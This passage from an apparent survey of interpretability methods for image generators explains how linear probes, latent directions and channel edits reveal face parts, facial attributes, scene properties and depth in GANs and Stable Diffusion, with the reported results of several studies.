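So single channels with a recognisable role are not unique to the GANs of 2018. Dravid and colleagues ablated matched channels only in a small language model, where performance dropped sharply, so their study doesn't show whether the causal findings of *GAN Dissection* hold in diffusion transformers. Their generators also produce an image in a single step, so the study can't show how matches vary with noise level.

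### Concepts spread over many channels

One-channel matching gives each channel one label, which can fail when a channel responds to several things or when a concept occupies several channels. *CoSy* (2024), which tests methods for describing channels in words, lists two limits: the label must come from a fixed set, and a channel can have only one. Later methods allow combinations of concepts. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) scores a channel by IoU against logical combinations such as "table and not chair", and *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) mentions others that use weighted sums of concepts. These methods help when a channel responds to several things, but they don't address concepts spread over several channels.

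A GAN channel that matches an object may not be the only one that produces it. Bau and colleagues used one window channel in a kitchen generator to predict whether an image would contain a large window, and the prediction was right 78.2% of the time. But the generator also made large windows when that channel was inactive, presumably through other channels. Tousi and colleagues could not remove a texture flaw from church images by ablating the top 20 channels on either of two automatically generated lists, but ablating 15 channels they picked by hand removed it.

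There is still some reason to look at single channels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) found that the channels of image-recognition networks matched human concepts better than random directions in the same space, even though those directions hold exactly the same information. The channels are therefore not an arbitrary set of axes, at least in networks of that kind.

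Dravid and colleagues propose a theory of which concepts get their own channel. A network has more features to represent than it has channels, so most features must share channels, which is called superposition. In their model, the features that reduce training loss most get their own channels, and the rest share. As networks grow, more features get their own channel, but the number that share grows faster. If the theory is right, a search for single channels will find the common, important concepts and systematically miss the rarer ones.

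Matching one channel at a time can miss a concept that is spread across many channels. Suppose a concept adds a signal of variance 1 to each of 100 channels, and each channel also carries unrelated activity of variance 9. Any one channel then has a correlation of only 0.32 with the concept, so one-channel matching would probably miss it. A linear probe can combine all the channels. Simply averaging them cuts the unrelated variance to 0.09, provided that activity is independent from channel to channel, and raises the correlation to 0.96.

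## Reading face parts from a GAN's feature maps

*Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Xu and Zheng, 2021) shows that a linear probe can outline the parts of a face generated by Progressive GAN, StyleGAN or StyleGAN2 almost as well as a nonlinear one. The probe, called the linear semantic extractor, combines thousands of channels, drawn from every layer of the generator except the last, to assign each pixel to a class such as nose, hair or skin.

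### One matrix per layer

The extractor applies a separate matrix of weights $T_i$ to each layer $i$, just as a single-layer probe applies $W$. It then enlarges each layer's grid of class scores to the size of the image and adds the grids together:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \mathrm{Enlarge}(T_i\, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature map of layer $i$, and $N$ is the number of layers. Each pixel goes to the class with the highest total.

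Despite its many matrices, this is a single linear map. As with a probe on one layer, enlarging the activations instead of the scores gives the same result. We can therefore enlarge all the feature maps first, then stack everything the layers hold for pixel $p$ into one long vector $X_p$:

$$S_p = \begin{bmatrix} T_1 & T_2 & \cdots & T_{N-1} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x^{\uparrow}_{1,p} \\ \vdots \\ x^{\uparrow}_{N-1,p} \end{bmatrix} = T X_p$$

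For StyleGAN2 faces, $X_p$ has 5,568 entries and $T$ has 15 rows, one per class, which makes 83,520 weights.

Xu and Zheng trained the extractor on 51,200 generated images and tested it on another 10,000. Segmentation networks produced all the labels, one for the faces and another for the bedrooms and churches.

### Linear against nonlinear extractors

For comparison, Xu and Zheng built two nonlinear extractors. One replaces each matrix with three convolutional layers and sums the results as before. The other merges the generator's layers step by step, from coarse to fine. The scores are mean IoU in percent:

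| Generator | Images | Linear | Nonlinear, summed | Nonlinear, coarse to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | Faces | 65.5 | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| Progressive GAN | Bedrooms | 33.2 | 34.3 | 30.7 |
| Progressive GAN | Churches | 51.3 | 53.0 | 49.5 |
| StyleGAN | Faces | 69.1 | 70.5 | 70.1 |
| StyleGAN | Bedrooms | 39.9 | 43.3 | 38.9 |
| StyleGAN | Churches | 35.4 | 37.8 | 34.0 |
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 79.7 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
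| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 53.9 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| StyleGAN2 | Churches | 37.7 | 38.7 | 35.3 |

On StyleGAN2, the linear extractor scores 1.6% below the best nonlinear extractor for faces, 2.6% below for churches and 3.4% below for bedrooms. On StyleGAN, the gap for bedrooms is nearly 8%.

The small gap between the linear and nonlinear extractors suggests that the generator's layers already encode face parts linearly, so a weighted sum of the feature maps is enough to identify them. If the parts were encoded only nonlinearly, the nonlinear extractors should have scored far higher, because they can compute nonlinear combinations of the features.

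The nonlinear extractors might have scored higher with a better design or more training. The coarse-to-fine extractor is more complex than the linear one, yet it scored lower on all six bedroom and church generators. Errors in the machine-made labels also limit every extractor's score, which can narrow the gaps between them. For bedrooms and churches, Xu and Zheng dropped every class on which all three extractors scored below 10%, so the mean scores exclude those classes.

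### Hats, eyeglasses and earrings

The averages hide large differences between classes. These are some of the IoU scores on StyleGAN2 faces, in percent:

| Class | Linear | Nonlinear, summed |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 95.9 | 97.0 |
| Nose | 94.7 | 95.4 |
| Hair | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| Eyes | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| Eyebrows | 83.5 | 88.2 |
| Clothes | 72.5 | 75.9 |
| Eyeglasses | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| Earrings | 22.8 | 34.0 |
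| Hats | 11.1 | 12.9 |

The paper's class scores for faces don't average to its reported means. Over the 14 classes it lists, the unweighted average is 76.4% for the linear extractor and 79.3% for the nonlinear one. This gap is 2.9 points, compared with 1.3 between the reported means, and earrings account for over a quarter of the larger gap.

Hats are a different problem, because the nonlinear extractors fail on them too. Xu and Zheng suspect that hats and eyeglasses are too rare in the training photographs for the GAN to learn them well. Their scoring method also penalises rare classes. They compute IoU for each image, then average over the images where either the probe or the label marks the class, so one stray "hat" pixel in an image of a bareheaded person adds a zero to the average.

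Suppose 500 of the 10,000 test images contain a hat, and the probe outlines those hats with an IoU of 80%. If it also marks a few stray hat pixels in 3,000 other images, the average IoU falls to 11%. A low score for hats could reflect frequent small false alarms as well as badly drawn hats.

### What one direction per class means

Each row of $T$ is a direction in a 5,568-dimensional space, and a pixel's score for a class depends on how far its vector extends in that class's direction. The extractor adds no constant, so doubling a pixel's vector doubles all its scores and leaves its class unchanged. The vectors in each class therefore fill a cone with its tip at the origin. The cone is convex, so the average of two "nose" vectors is also a "nose" vector.

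"One direction per class" is imprecise, though, because here too the classification depends only on the differences between rows, such as the nose row minus the skin row.

A stricter test is whether one direction and one cut-off can separate noses from everything else. *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2022) trained classifiers of this kind. They scored 81.7% on StyleGAN2 faces, compared with 82.7% for the ordinary linear extractor on the same features. On StyleGAN bedrooms, they scored 30.9%, compared with 37.3% for the ordinary extractor. Face parts therefore pass the stricter test, but objects in bedrooms do less well.

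The direction for a class also differs from the average of its vectors. Xu and Zheng assigned each pixel to the class with the nearest average and judged the resulting masks reasonable by eye. When Xu and colleagues measured this method on StyleGAN2 faces, it scored only 49.6%, probably because pixels of one class vary a great deal. For example, hair can be dark or blond. A linear probe can ignore the channels that carry this difference, but the distance to the average depends on every channel.

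### Which layers hold the face parts

When all the layers are stacked, the size of the extractor's weights is a poor guide to which layer carries a concept. If two layers contain the same signal for "nose", the extractor can put all its weight on either one, or split it between them, and produce the same scores.

In an appendix, Xu and Zheng also report training each layer's scores separately to match the labels. They show the results only as pictures, in which outlines become finer from layer to layer and the richest detail often appears near the middle of the network.

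Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn (2021), in *Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation*, put numbers on this. They trained a small convolutional network to find face parts from StyleGAN2's feature maps, using just one labelled face. Their IoU weights each class by its number of pixels:

| Layers used | Weighted IoU |
|---|---|
| 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 | 59.6% |
| 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 | 79.1% |
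| 64 × 64 to 512 × 512 | 69.0% |
| All of these | 77.9% |

With only one training face, the middle layers' small lead over the full stack could be chance. Their lead of 10 to 20 points over the coarse and fine layers is more convincing. *Editing in Style* also supports using the middle layers, reporting that StyleGAN's first 32 × 32 layer appeared, by eye, to separate objects and parts best.

Part of the explanation may be geometric. *Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) calculates how much of a 256-pixel StyleGAN2 image one location in a feature map can influence. At the 8 × 8 stage, a location can affect an area 251 pixels wide, which is nearly the whole picture. At 32 × 32 the area is 59 pixels wide, about the size of a mouth or an eye, and at 128 × 128 it is 11 pixels wide. These widths limit what a location can affect but don't establish what it represents.

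Later layers also contain the face parts. Xu and colleagues reached their 82.7% with only five layers, one for each grid size from 64 × 64 up, using 50,000 labelled images. The main advantage of the middle layers may therefore be that a probe needs fewer labels to read them.

### Learning from a few labelled faces

Xu and Zheng also trained their linear extractor on very small sets of StyleGAN2 images, still with machine-made labels. For faces, the mean IoU over five runs was 55.6% with one training image, 64.8% with four, 68.4% with eight and 70.2% with sixteen, which is 88% of the score with the full training set. Scores for bedrooms were lower, at 21.5% with one image and 42.2% with sixteen, compared with 53.9% with the full training set.

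If a direction learned from one face can locate noses on thousands of others, the generator must encode noses similarly across faces. Some of the shortfall from training on one face is unavoidable, because a training face without a hat has no hat pixels to learn from.

Tritrong and colleagues also compared linear and nonlinear probes trained on one labelled face. The linear probe scored 74.0%, while networks with one and two hidden layers scored 72.2% and 74.1%. The network with two hidden layers produced better edges around hair. But a more flexible probe is unlikely to show an advantage with so little training data, so this result is weaker support for a linear encoding than Xu and Zheng's comparison.

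Tritrong and colleagues also repeated the procedure on networks trained for other tasks on face photographs, which partly tests whether the results depend on the GAN's features and not just the probe. With one labelled face, the GAN's features gave 77.9%, an autoencoder's gave 51.6%, and those from a network that colours black-and-white photographs gave 49.1%. The networks differed in design as well as task, so this comparison doesn't replace testing an untrained copy of the GAN.

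In another experiment, they drew meaningless shapes on a face and trained their network to find the same regions on other faces. It did so consistently, even when a change of pose stretched the region. The feature maps evidently encode where on a face each pixel lies, so a probe that finds a face part such as the nose may be using this positional information instead of a specific representation of that part. The networks in this experiment had hidden layers, so it is unclear whether a linear probe could also learn the meaningless shapes.

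*DatasetGAN* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues, 2021) used a few labelled faces to generate a large labelled dataset. An annotator labelled up to 34 kinds of part on 16 StyleGAN faces, taking almost 20 minutes per face. Zhang and colleagues stacked the feature maps much as Xu and Zheng did, but trained ten nonlinear classifiers that vote on each pixel. They then generated 10,000 labelled faces, discarded the 10% on which the classifiers disagreed most, and trained a separate segmentation network on the rest.

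On real photographs, that network scored a mean IoU of 70.0% over eight classes, compared with 65.5% for the best alternative trained on equally few labels. Over all 34 classes, it scored 53.5%. Most errors involved thin parts, such as wrinkles, or parts without a visible boundary. These results support reading face parts from few labels, but Zhang and colleagues did not try a linear classifier, so it remains unknown whether one would be enough.

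Papers still often refer to DatasetGAN. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes its method and results. *Task-Conditioned Detail Allocation for Synthetic Segmentation Data* (2026) lists it beside DiffuMask and Dataset Diffusion, newer tools that also generate images with matching masks.

### Finding face parts without labels

If face parts are natural groupings in the feature maps, a clustering algorithm should find them without labels. *Editing in Style* collected activation vectors from one layer across 200 generated images and grouped them by direction using k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, then moves the centres until the groups stop changing. It had no information about where in the image each vector came from. At the 32 × 32 layer of StyleGAN, the groups matched eyes, noses and mouths in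 faces, and beds, pillows and windows in bedrooms. The researchers, however, chose the layer and the number of groups by eye, and merged groups that covered the same part.

K-means assumes that each group gathers around its centre, which the poor results with class averages call into question. Xu and colleagues designed an alternative, KLiSH, that looks for groups a linear classifier can separate. It starts with many small k-means clusters and then repeats three steps:

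1. Train a linear classifier for each cluster to separate it from all the others.
2. Find the cluster that its classifier recovers worst, measured by IoU.
3. Merge it with the cluster whose classifier responds most similarly across the images.

The user decides when KLiSH stops. At 26 clusters on StyleGAN2 faces, its best matching of clusters to face parts had a mean IoU of 56.3%, compared with 52.6% for k-means. It even separated upper lips from lower lips. Its score is well below the 82.7% of a linear probe trained with labels, but it suggests that at least the main face parts stand out in the features, whereas the network learned the meaningless shapes only because someone had drawn them.

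Xu and colleagues then used the clusters to label 50,000 generated faces and trained a segmentation network on them. The network scored 47.2% on real photographs, but zero on both hats and earrings. A network trained with labels from a linear extractor scored about the same (47.1%) when the extractor was trained on one labelled face, and 58.5% when it was trained on ten.

### Editing face parts

Xu and Zheng used their extractor to control the generator. The user supplies a layout of face parts, and a search adjusts the latent code until the extractor's output matches the layout. With an extractor trained on eight labelled faces, the generated faces matched the requested layouts with a mean IoU of 39.4%, measured by a separate segmentation network. Searching with that segmentation network instead gave 34.3%, although it did better than the extractor on churches. The extractor's output therefore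 still tracks the picture when a search optimizes that output. Because changing the latent code changes every layer, the experiment can't show whether the later layers use the directions that the extractor reads.

Edits inside the generator come closer to answering that. *Editing in Style* took the channels most active in one part of the face and copied their scales from another generated face. Across 50,000 faces, changes to the eyes and mouth mostly affected only those parts, but changing the nose slightly altered the rest of the face. The generator does not control noses and skin fully independently, even though a probe can tell them apart with few errors.

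Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, edited the feature maps themselves. Without labels, they broke the maps down into a set of regions and a set of appearance vectors that can fill them:

$$Z_i \approx A \Lambda_i P^{\top}$$

Here $Z_i$ is the feature map of image $i$, with channels as rows and locations as columns. The columns of $A$ are the appearances, those of $P$ are the regions, and $\Lambda_i$ gives the amount of each appearance in each region. Changing the appearance at chosen locations changed only that part of the picture, which could be as small as a single eye. Filling an object's location with the "background" appearance removed the object in all five GAN designs that Oldfield and colleagues tested, including Progressive GAN and three versions of StyleGAN. The later layers clearly respond to these appearance vectors, but the vectors come from factorising the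 feature maps and may differ from the directions of a linear probe.

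## Facial attributes and scene properties in a GAN's latent codes

A probe can also be applied to the latent code, before any image-making layer has run. The code has no spatial layout, so the probe can't outline a nose, but it can test for properties of the whole picture, such as whether a face is old or a room is well lit. The code determines nearly everything in the picture, so the open question is whether a weighted sum of the code's values can predict these properties.

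In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) tried this on five facial attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They called the method InterFaceGAN. A longer version, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), also measures how edits affect other attributes and which layers respond.

### Training the probe

Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces with a Progressive GAN. A ResNet-50 trained on CelebA, a labelled collection of celebrity photographs, scored every face for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. It also located the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, and the researchers used these positions to work out whether the head was turned left or right.

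For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They left out the others because the scorer is unreliable on ambiguous faces, such as those of middle-aged people. They then trained a linear support vector machine on 70% of the selected faces, using each face's latent code of 512 numbers as input. This type of classifier separates two groups with a flat boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between them.

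They tested each boundary on the other 6,000 selected faces and on the 480,000 faces they had left out. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Test faces | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 clear cases | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| 480,000 others | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

Accuracy is over 95% on the clear cases but can be as low as 75% on the others, partly because many labels in the larger set are doubtful. We should expect a large gap even with perfect labels. Suppose half of all faces count as old, and a face's age score has a correlation of 0.71 with its code's position along the probe's direction. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the probe classifies 75% of all faces correctly, but about 99% of those in the top and bottom 2% of scores. A direction can therefore classify clear cases accurately while accounting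 for only half of the variance in the score.

The 80.1% accuracy for eyeglasses is hard to interpret because glasses were rare in the generated faces, which is one reason Shen and colleagues generated so many images. If fewer than one face in five has glasses, always answering "no glasses" would score over 80%.

### Moving a code across the boundary

Let $n$ be the boundary's normal vector, the direction at right angles to it, scaled to length 1. Shen and colleagues assume that the attribute's score is proportional to the code's signed distance from the boundary:

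$$f(G(z)) = \lambda\, n^{\top} z$$

Here $f$ is the scorer, $G$ is the generator, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. (The boundary passes through the origin. Allowing an offset made little difference.) Adding $\alpha n$ to the code then gives

$$f(G(z + \alpha n)) = \lambda\, n^{\top} z + \lambda \alpha\, n^{\top} n = f(G(z)) + \lambda\alpha,$$

because $n^{\top} n = 1$. A positive $\alpha$ makes the face older, for example, and a negative one makes it younger. Moving at right angles to $n$ leaves the score alone, so the normal is the direction that changes it most for a given distance.

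The entries of $z$ are independent standard normal numbers, so $n^{\top} z$ is also standard normal. One unit of $\alpha$ is therefore one standard deviation, and fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary. Shen and colleagues found that edits worked well near the boundary, but beyond about 5 units the face no longer looked like the same person.

The pose edit turned heads smoothly, although the probe was trained only to distinguish "left" from "right". It also produced profile views, which were scarce in the training photographs. The researchers also labelled 4,000 flawed images by hand and found a direction for image quality, which they used to repair some of the flaws.

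*Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) still applies this method, using it on StyleGAN2 face textures. It takes larger steps for latent codes that are further from the boundary on the side without the attribute.

### Attributes that change together

Making a Progressive GAN face older also tended to make it male. Shen and colleagues measured such entanglement in two ways, by the cosine of the angle between two directions and by the correlation between the two scores over all 500,000 faces:

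| Pair | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |

The other six pairs had cosines between −0.06 and 0.04. The two columns should agree if the linear assumption holds. When the entries of $z$ are independent standard normals, the covariance of $n_1^{\top} z$ and $n_2^{\top} z$ is $n_1^{\top} n_2$, which is also the cosine between the two directions. The close match between the columns gives the assumption some support.

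To change attribute 1 without attribute 2, Shen and colleagues subtract from the first direction its projection onto the second:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^{\top} n_2)\, n_2$$

This new direction is at right angles to $n_2$, since $n_2^{\top} n_1' = n_1^{\top} n_2 - n_1^{\top} n_2 = 0$. On the linear model, moving along it leaves the second score unchanged, while the first rises by

$$\lambda_1 \alpha\, n_1^{\top} n_1' = \lambda_1 \alpha \left(1 - (n_1^{\top} n_2)^2\right).$$

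The cosine between the age and gender directions is 0.49, so an age edit projected to hold gender fixed keeps 76% of its effect on age. An edit that adds glasses while holding age and gender fixed keeps 71% of its effect. In the published examples, the projected edits aged a woman without making her look male and added glasses without ageing the face. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026), which uses projection in a diffusion-based face generator, cautions that it can weaken the intended edit when attributes genuinely overlap.

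Much of the entanglement seems to come from the training photographs. Shen and colleagues ran their scorer on the real faces used to train the GAN and found correlations very close to those in the generated faces. In that dataset, older men wear glasses more often. Smile and gender were uncorrelated there, but they were correlated in the more varied dataset used to train StyleGAN.

The scorer may also contribute to the correlation, because it too was trained on celebrity photographs. *StyleSpace Analysis* found that a lipstick classifier often missed lipstick on men, and a grey-hair classifier often missed grey hair on women. Errors like these would make the scores for two attributes correlate even if the generator varied the attributes independently. Comparing real with generated faces doesn't reveal the problem, since both were scored with the same classifier.

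### StyleGAN's raw and transformed codes

StyleGAN has two codes that can be probed, the random vector $z$ and the transformed vector $w$. Karras and colleagues argued that $z$ has to be entangled. If the training photographs include no long-haired men, the generator has to distort the mapping from codes to images so that no $z$ produces one, because $z$ must follow a fixed distribution with no gaps. The distribution of $w$ can take any shape, so it can leave a gap for the missing combination and let attributes vary along straighter directions.

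They tested this with linear support vector machines for 40 attributes, using 100,000 codes whose images a classifier had labelled confidently. Their score measures how uncertain the labels remain given the probe's predictions; lower is better, and perfect separation would give 1. A traditional generator's $z$ scored 10.78, while StyleGAN's $w$ scored 3.79. Adding an eight-layer transformation to the traditional generator worsened the score of its $z$ to 170.29, but the transformed code scored 6.52, so a generator can evidently work from an input that separates attributes poorly if it has layers to separate them.

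Shen and colleagues also found that their boundaries separated attributes better in $w$ than in $z$. Edits in the two spaces looked much alike near the boundary, but $w$ was better for most attributes over longer distances. They used a face-recognition network to measure how much an edit changed the face's identity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Age edits scored 0.28 in $w$ and 0.47 in $z$, but pose edits were slightly worse in $w$, at 0.46 against 0.41.

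The attributes were not fully separated in $w$, even though their five directions were almost at right angles to one another. An edit that raised the age score by 0.54 barely changed the gender score (0.03) but raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20. Projection can't fix this, because there is almost nothing to subtract. Under a linear model, an edit at right angles to the eyeglasses direction should not change the eyeglasses score, so either the scores are not linear in $w$ or the fitted directions are inaccurate. Shen and colleagues suspect the directions and suggest trying nonlinear classifiers.

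The choice of code matters less for some methods. *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Generative Model's Latent Space for Controlled Iris Image Augmentations* (2025) edits iris images by following gradients instead of a fixed direction. It found no significant difference between $z$ and $w$ in image quality or identity preservation, though searches in $w$ reached the target faster.

### Testing one layer at a time

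In a Progressive GAN, the code enters only at the first layer. In StyleGAN, each layer $\ell$ computes its channels' scales and offsets from $w$ with its own learned linear map:

$$y^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)} w + b^{(\ell)}$$

Before applying these settings, StyleGAN resets each channel to mean 0 and variance 1, which erases the scale and offset that the previous layer set. As Karras and colleagues point out, each layer's settings therefore control only one convolution before the next layer's settings replace them. A researcher can shift the code only at chosen layers and see what changes in the picture.

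Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, applied this approach to rooms. Their main StyleGAN was trained on images of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. They generated 500,000 images and used existing networks to score them for room layout, 365 scene categories and 102 attributes such as "wood" and "indoor lighting". For each property, they trained a linear support vector machine on the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring images.

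They were right not to rely on the accuracy of these probes. For a bedroom generator, even the least accurate attribute probe, the one for "railroad", reached 72.3%. An attribute network gives some bedrooms higher railroad scores than others even when none contains a railroad, and a probe can learn to predict those differences from the latent code.

So Yang and colleagues shifted the codes and scored the new images, a step they call re-scoring:

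$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\Big(F_i\big(G(z^k + \lambda n_i)\big) - F_i\big(G(z^k)\big),\; 0\Big)$$

$F_i$ is the score for property $i$, $n_i$ is the unit normal of its boundary, and $\lambda = 2$ is the step size (a distance here, not Shen's constant). They averaged over $K = 1{,}000$ fresh images. For the layer tests, they shifted $y^{(\ell)}$ instead of $z$. For bedrooms, the method ranked "wood" and "indoor lighting" highly and filtered out "enclosed area", which can't vary because it is true of every bedroom.

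The formula counts increases in the score and ignores decreases, so a shift that moves the score up and down at random still gets a positive $\Delta s_i$. The measure is therefore better for ranking properties than for showing that any one of them responds to the shift.

### Layers for layout, objects, attributes and colour

Each kind of property responded most at a different stage of the 14-layer generator. Yang and colleagues also asked 20 people which group of layers gave the most suitable edits, using 500 generated images. Most chose the group that re-scoring had identified:

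| Property | Layers, counted from 0 | Grid | People choosing these layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room layout | 0–1 | 4 × 4 | 95% |
| Objects that define the scene | 2–5 | 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 | 90% |
| Attributes such as lighting | 6–11 | 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 | 85% |
| Colour scheme | 12–13 | 256 × 256 | 75% |

The other votes all went to neighbouring groups. The order roughly matches the results of Bau and colleagues, who found object channels towards the middle of Progressive GANs.

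The researchers moved the latent codes of 500 living rooms across the boundary into bedrooms and segmented the images before and after, to find what distinguishes the two room types in the generator. Sofas turned into beds and pillows, and a further move turned beds into dining tables and chairs. Walls and floors mostly stayed the same, and a lamp could stay in the same position.

In another test, they shifted only the first two layers, along the directions for layout, objects, lighting and colour in turn. All four shifts changed only the layout. The effect of a shift thus depends more on the layer than on the direction. Shifting every layer along the lighting direction also changed the furniture, but shifting only layers 6 to 11 did not.

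BigGAN, like StyleGAN, feeds its latent code to every layer, and in both models the later half of the layers gave the best control over scene attributes.

### The same test on faces

Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on an 18-layer StyleGAN trained on faces. They shifted $w$ at one group of layers at a time and recorded how much the target attribute's score rose:

| Attribute | 0–1 (4 × 4) | 2–3 (8 × 8) | 4–5 (16 × 16) | 6–7 (32 × 32) | 8–17 (64 × 64 and up) | All layers |
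|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Gender | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Smile | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Age | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

Pose depends mainly on the 4 × 4 layers, which also set the layout of a room. Pose and layout are both matters of viewpoint, so the two studies agree here. Gender depends almost entirely on the 8 × 8 layers, and age depends on layers at three grid sizes. None of the five attributes responds much to the last ten layers, partly because of which attributes were chosen. Shen and colleagues think those layers control skin colour and background, but they had no classifier for either.

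A more recent study uses no scoring networks. In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) trained a StyleGAN2 on 10,080 computer-made paintings of objects, in which they had set the shape, lighting, gloss, style and colour themselves. A second network converted each picture into a separate 512-number code for each of the generator's 16 layers. They then estimated how much information each layer's code contained about one factor once the others were known, and subtracted the amount they got with shuffled labels.

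Shape and lighting appeared in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, painting style in layer 8 and colour in layers 9 to 15. A linear probe on layer 6 ranked unseen pictures by gloss with a rank correlation of 0.97. These results confirm the order from layout to colour with exact labels. Lighting comes earlier here than in Yang's rooms, but here it means where the light comes from, while in the rooms it was an attribute such as "indoor lighting". The codes also came from a separately trained network, which may have affected how the factors were divided between layers.

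An edit meant for one group of layers can still change another. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) examined a StyleGAN2 editor's attempt to give a man a fringe. The edit also changed the layers associated with gender, face shape and make-up. The paper attributes this to a training set in which most people with fringes are women.

### What a code can and can't reveal

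Probes on feature maps, unlike probes on $w$, can show where a property is in the picture and at which layer it becomes readable. Every layer receives the same $w$, so a probe on it would give the same result for every layer. The layer results for rooms and faces come from the shifts, for which the probe supplied only the directions.

A latent code is easy to change without breaking the generator. A typical $z$ has a length of about 23, so a shift of two or three units produces another ordinary code, and the whole network runs as it would for any random input. Overwriting part of a feature map, by contrast, may create a combination of activations that the generator would never produce, which makes odd results harder to interpret.

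A successful shift still doesn't prove that the generator uses exactly the probe's direction, because any direction that lies partly along the right one will raise the score. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) applies the same method to vectors that represent a person in a text-to-image model. It warns that a support vector machine may rely on a few very informative dimensions and miss others that the attribute needs, so that large edits fail. The paper therefore also computes a direction from the difference between the average vectors for people with and without the attribute.

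### One channel for one attribute

*StyleSpace Analysis* also compared StyleGAN2's channel scales with its two codes. A generator of 1,024-pixel faces has 6,048 scales for its feature maps and another 3,040 for the layers that convert feature maps to colours. The researchers trained predictors of 31 facial attributes on each representation and scored them from 0 to 1:

| Representation | Each number reflects only one attribute | Each attribute depends on only one number | Accuracy |
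|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| $w$ | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Channel scales | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Attributes are about as easy to predict from $w$ as from the channel scales, but in $w$ they are spread over more numbers. This makes sense because each entry of $w$ affects all the channels of a layer.

To find the channel for an attribute, the researchers collected 1,000 generated faces that clearly had it. They ranked channels by how far each one's average scale in these faces differed from its average over all faces, relative to how much it varied among the 1,000. Then they changed the top 30 channels one at a time to see the effect. For 16 of 26 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute alone or nearly so, and in 14 of those cases the top-ranked channel did. Often, 10 to 30 example faces were enough to find the channel.

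The positions of these channels partly agree with Shen's layer test. Four channels for eyeglasses are at 8 × 8 and the one for smiling is at 16 × 16, but the gender channel is at 32 × 32, where shifting Shen's gender direction had almost no effect. The two tests used different generators and different edits. Editing the single channel did not change the hairstyle and changed the face only slightly, whereas a direction learned from thousands of men and women is likely to include everything that tends to differ between them.

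When the researchers changed gender, grey hair or lipstick by equal amounts with both methods, InterFaceGAN also altered other attributes more than the single channels did. Its grey-hair edit, for instance, added wrinkles. Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, found single scales for particular mouth and eye movements in a StyleGAN2 trained on monkey faces, so such controls aren't limited to human portraits.

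*StyleSpace Analysis* found no single channel that cleanly controlled any of ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses each had their own channel, and all three are more common in older people. This correlation may also explain why Shen's age direction kept adding glasses. The generator may control the features that make a face look old without having a separate control for age.

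## Scene depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

To draw a convincing room, an image generator has to make near objects larger than far ones and show them blocking whatever is behind them. In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion v1 internally represents how far away objects are while it generates an image. They fitted linear probes for scene depth and for the foreground at every denoising step, then used the probes to alter the model's activations and checked whether the image changed to match.

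### Pictures, labels and probes

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, each from its own prompt and starting noise in 15 denoising steps. They chose version 1 because it was trained without depth information, whereas Stable Diffusion 2 came with a variant that takes a depth map as input.

Two other networks supplied the labels. TRACER divides a picture into foreground and background by outlining the object that stands out most. MiDaS estimates scene depth from a single image. Its values are relative, with no fixed unit, and inverted, so nearer surfaces get larger values.

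The researchers discarded pictures with explicit content, visible distortion (about a tenth of the total), no depth (such as comic art), or no object that TRACER could find. They used 246 of the remaining 617 pictures for training and 371 for testing. This selection keeps out many bad labels, but the scores apply only to pictures with a clear subject and a plausible spatial layout.

Each of the 16 self-attention layers had one foreground probe and one depth probe at each of the 15 steps, for a total of 480. The foreground probes were trained with cross-entropy loss and the depth probes with Huber loss, which works like squared error for small errors but penalises large ones less.

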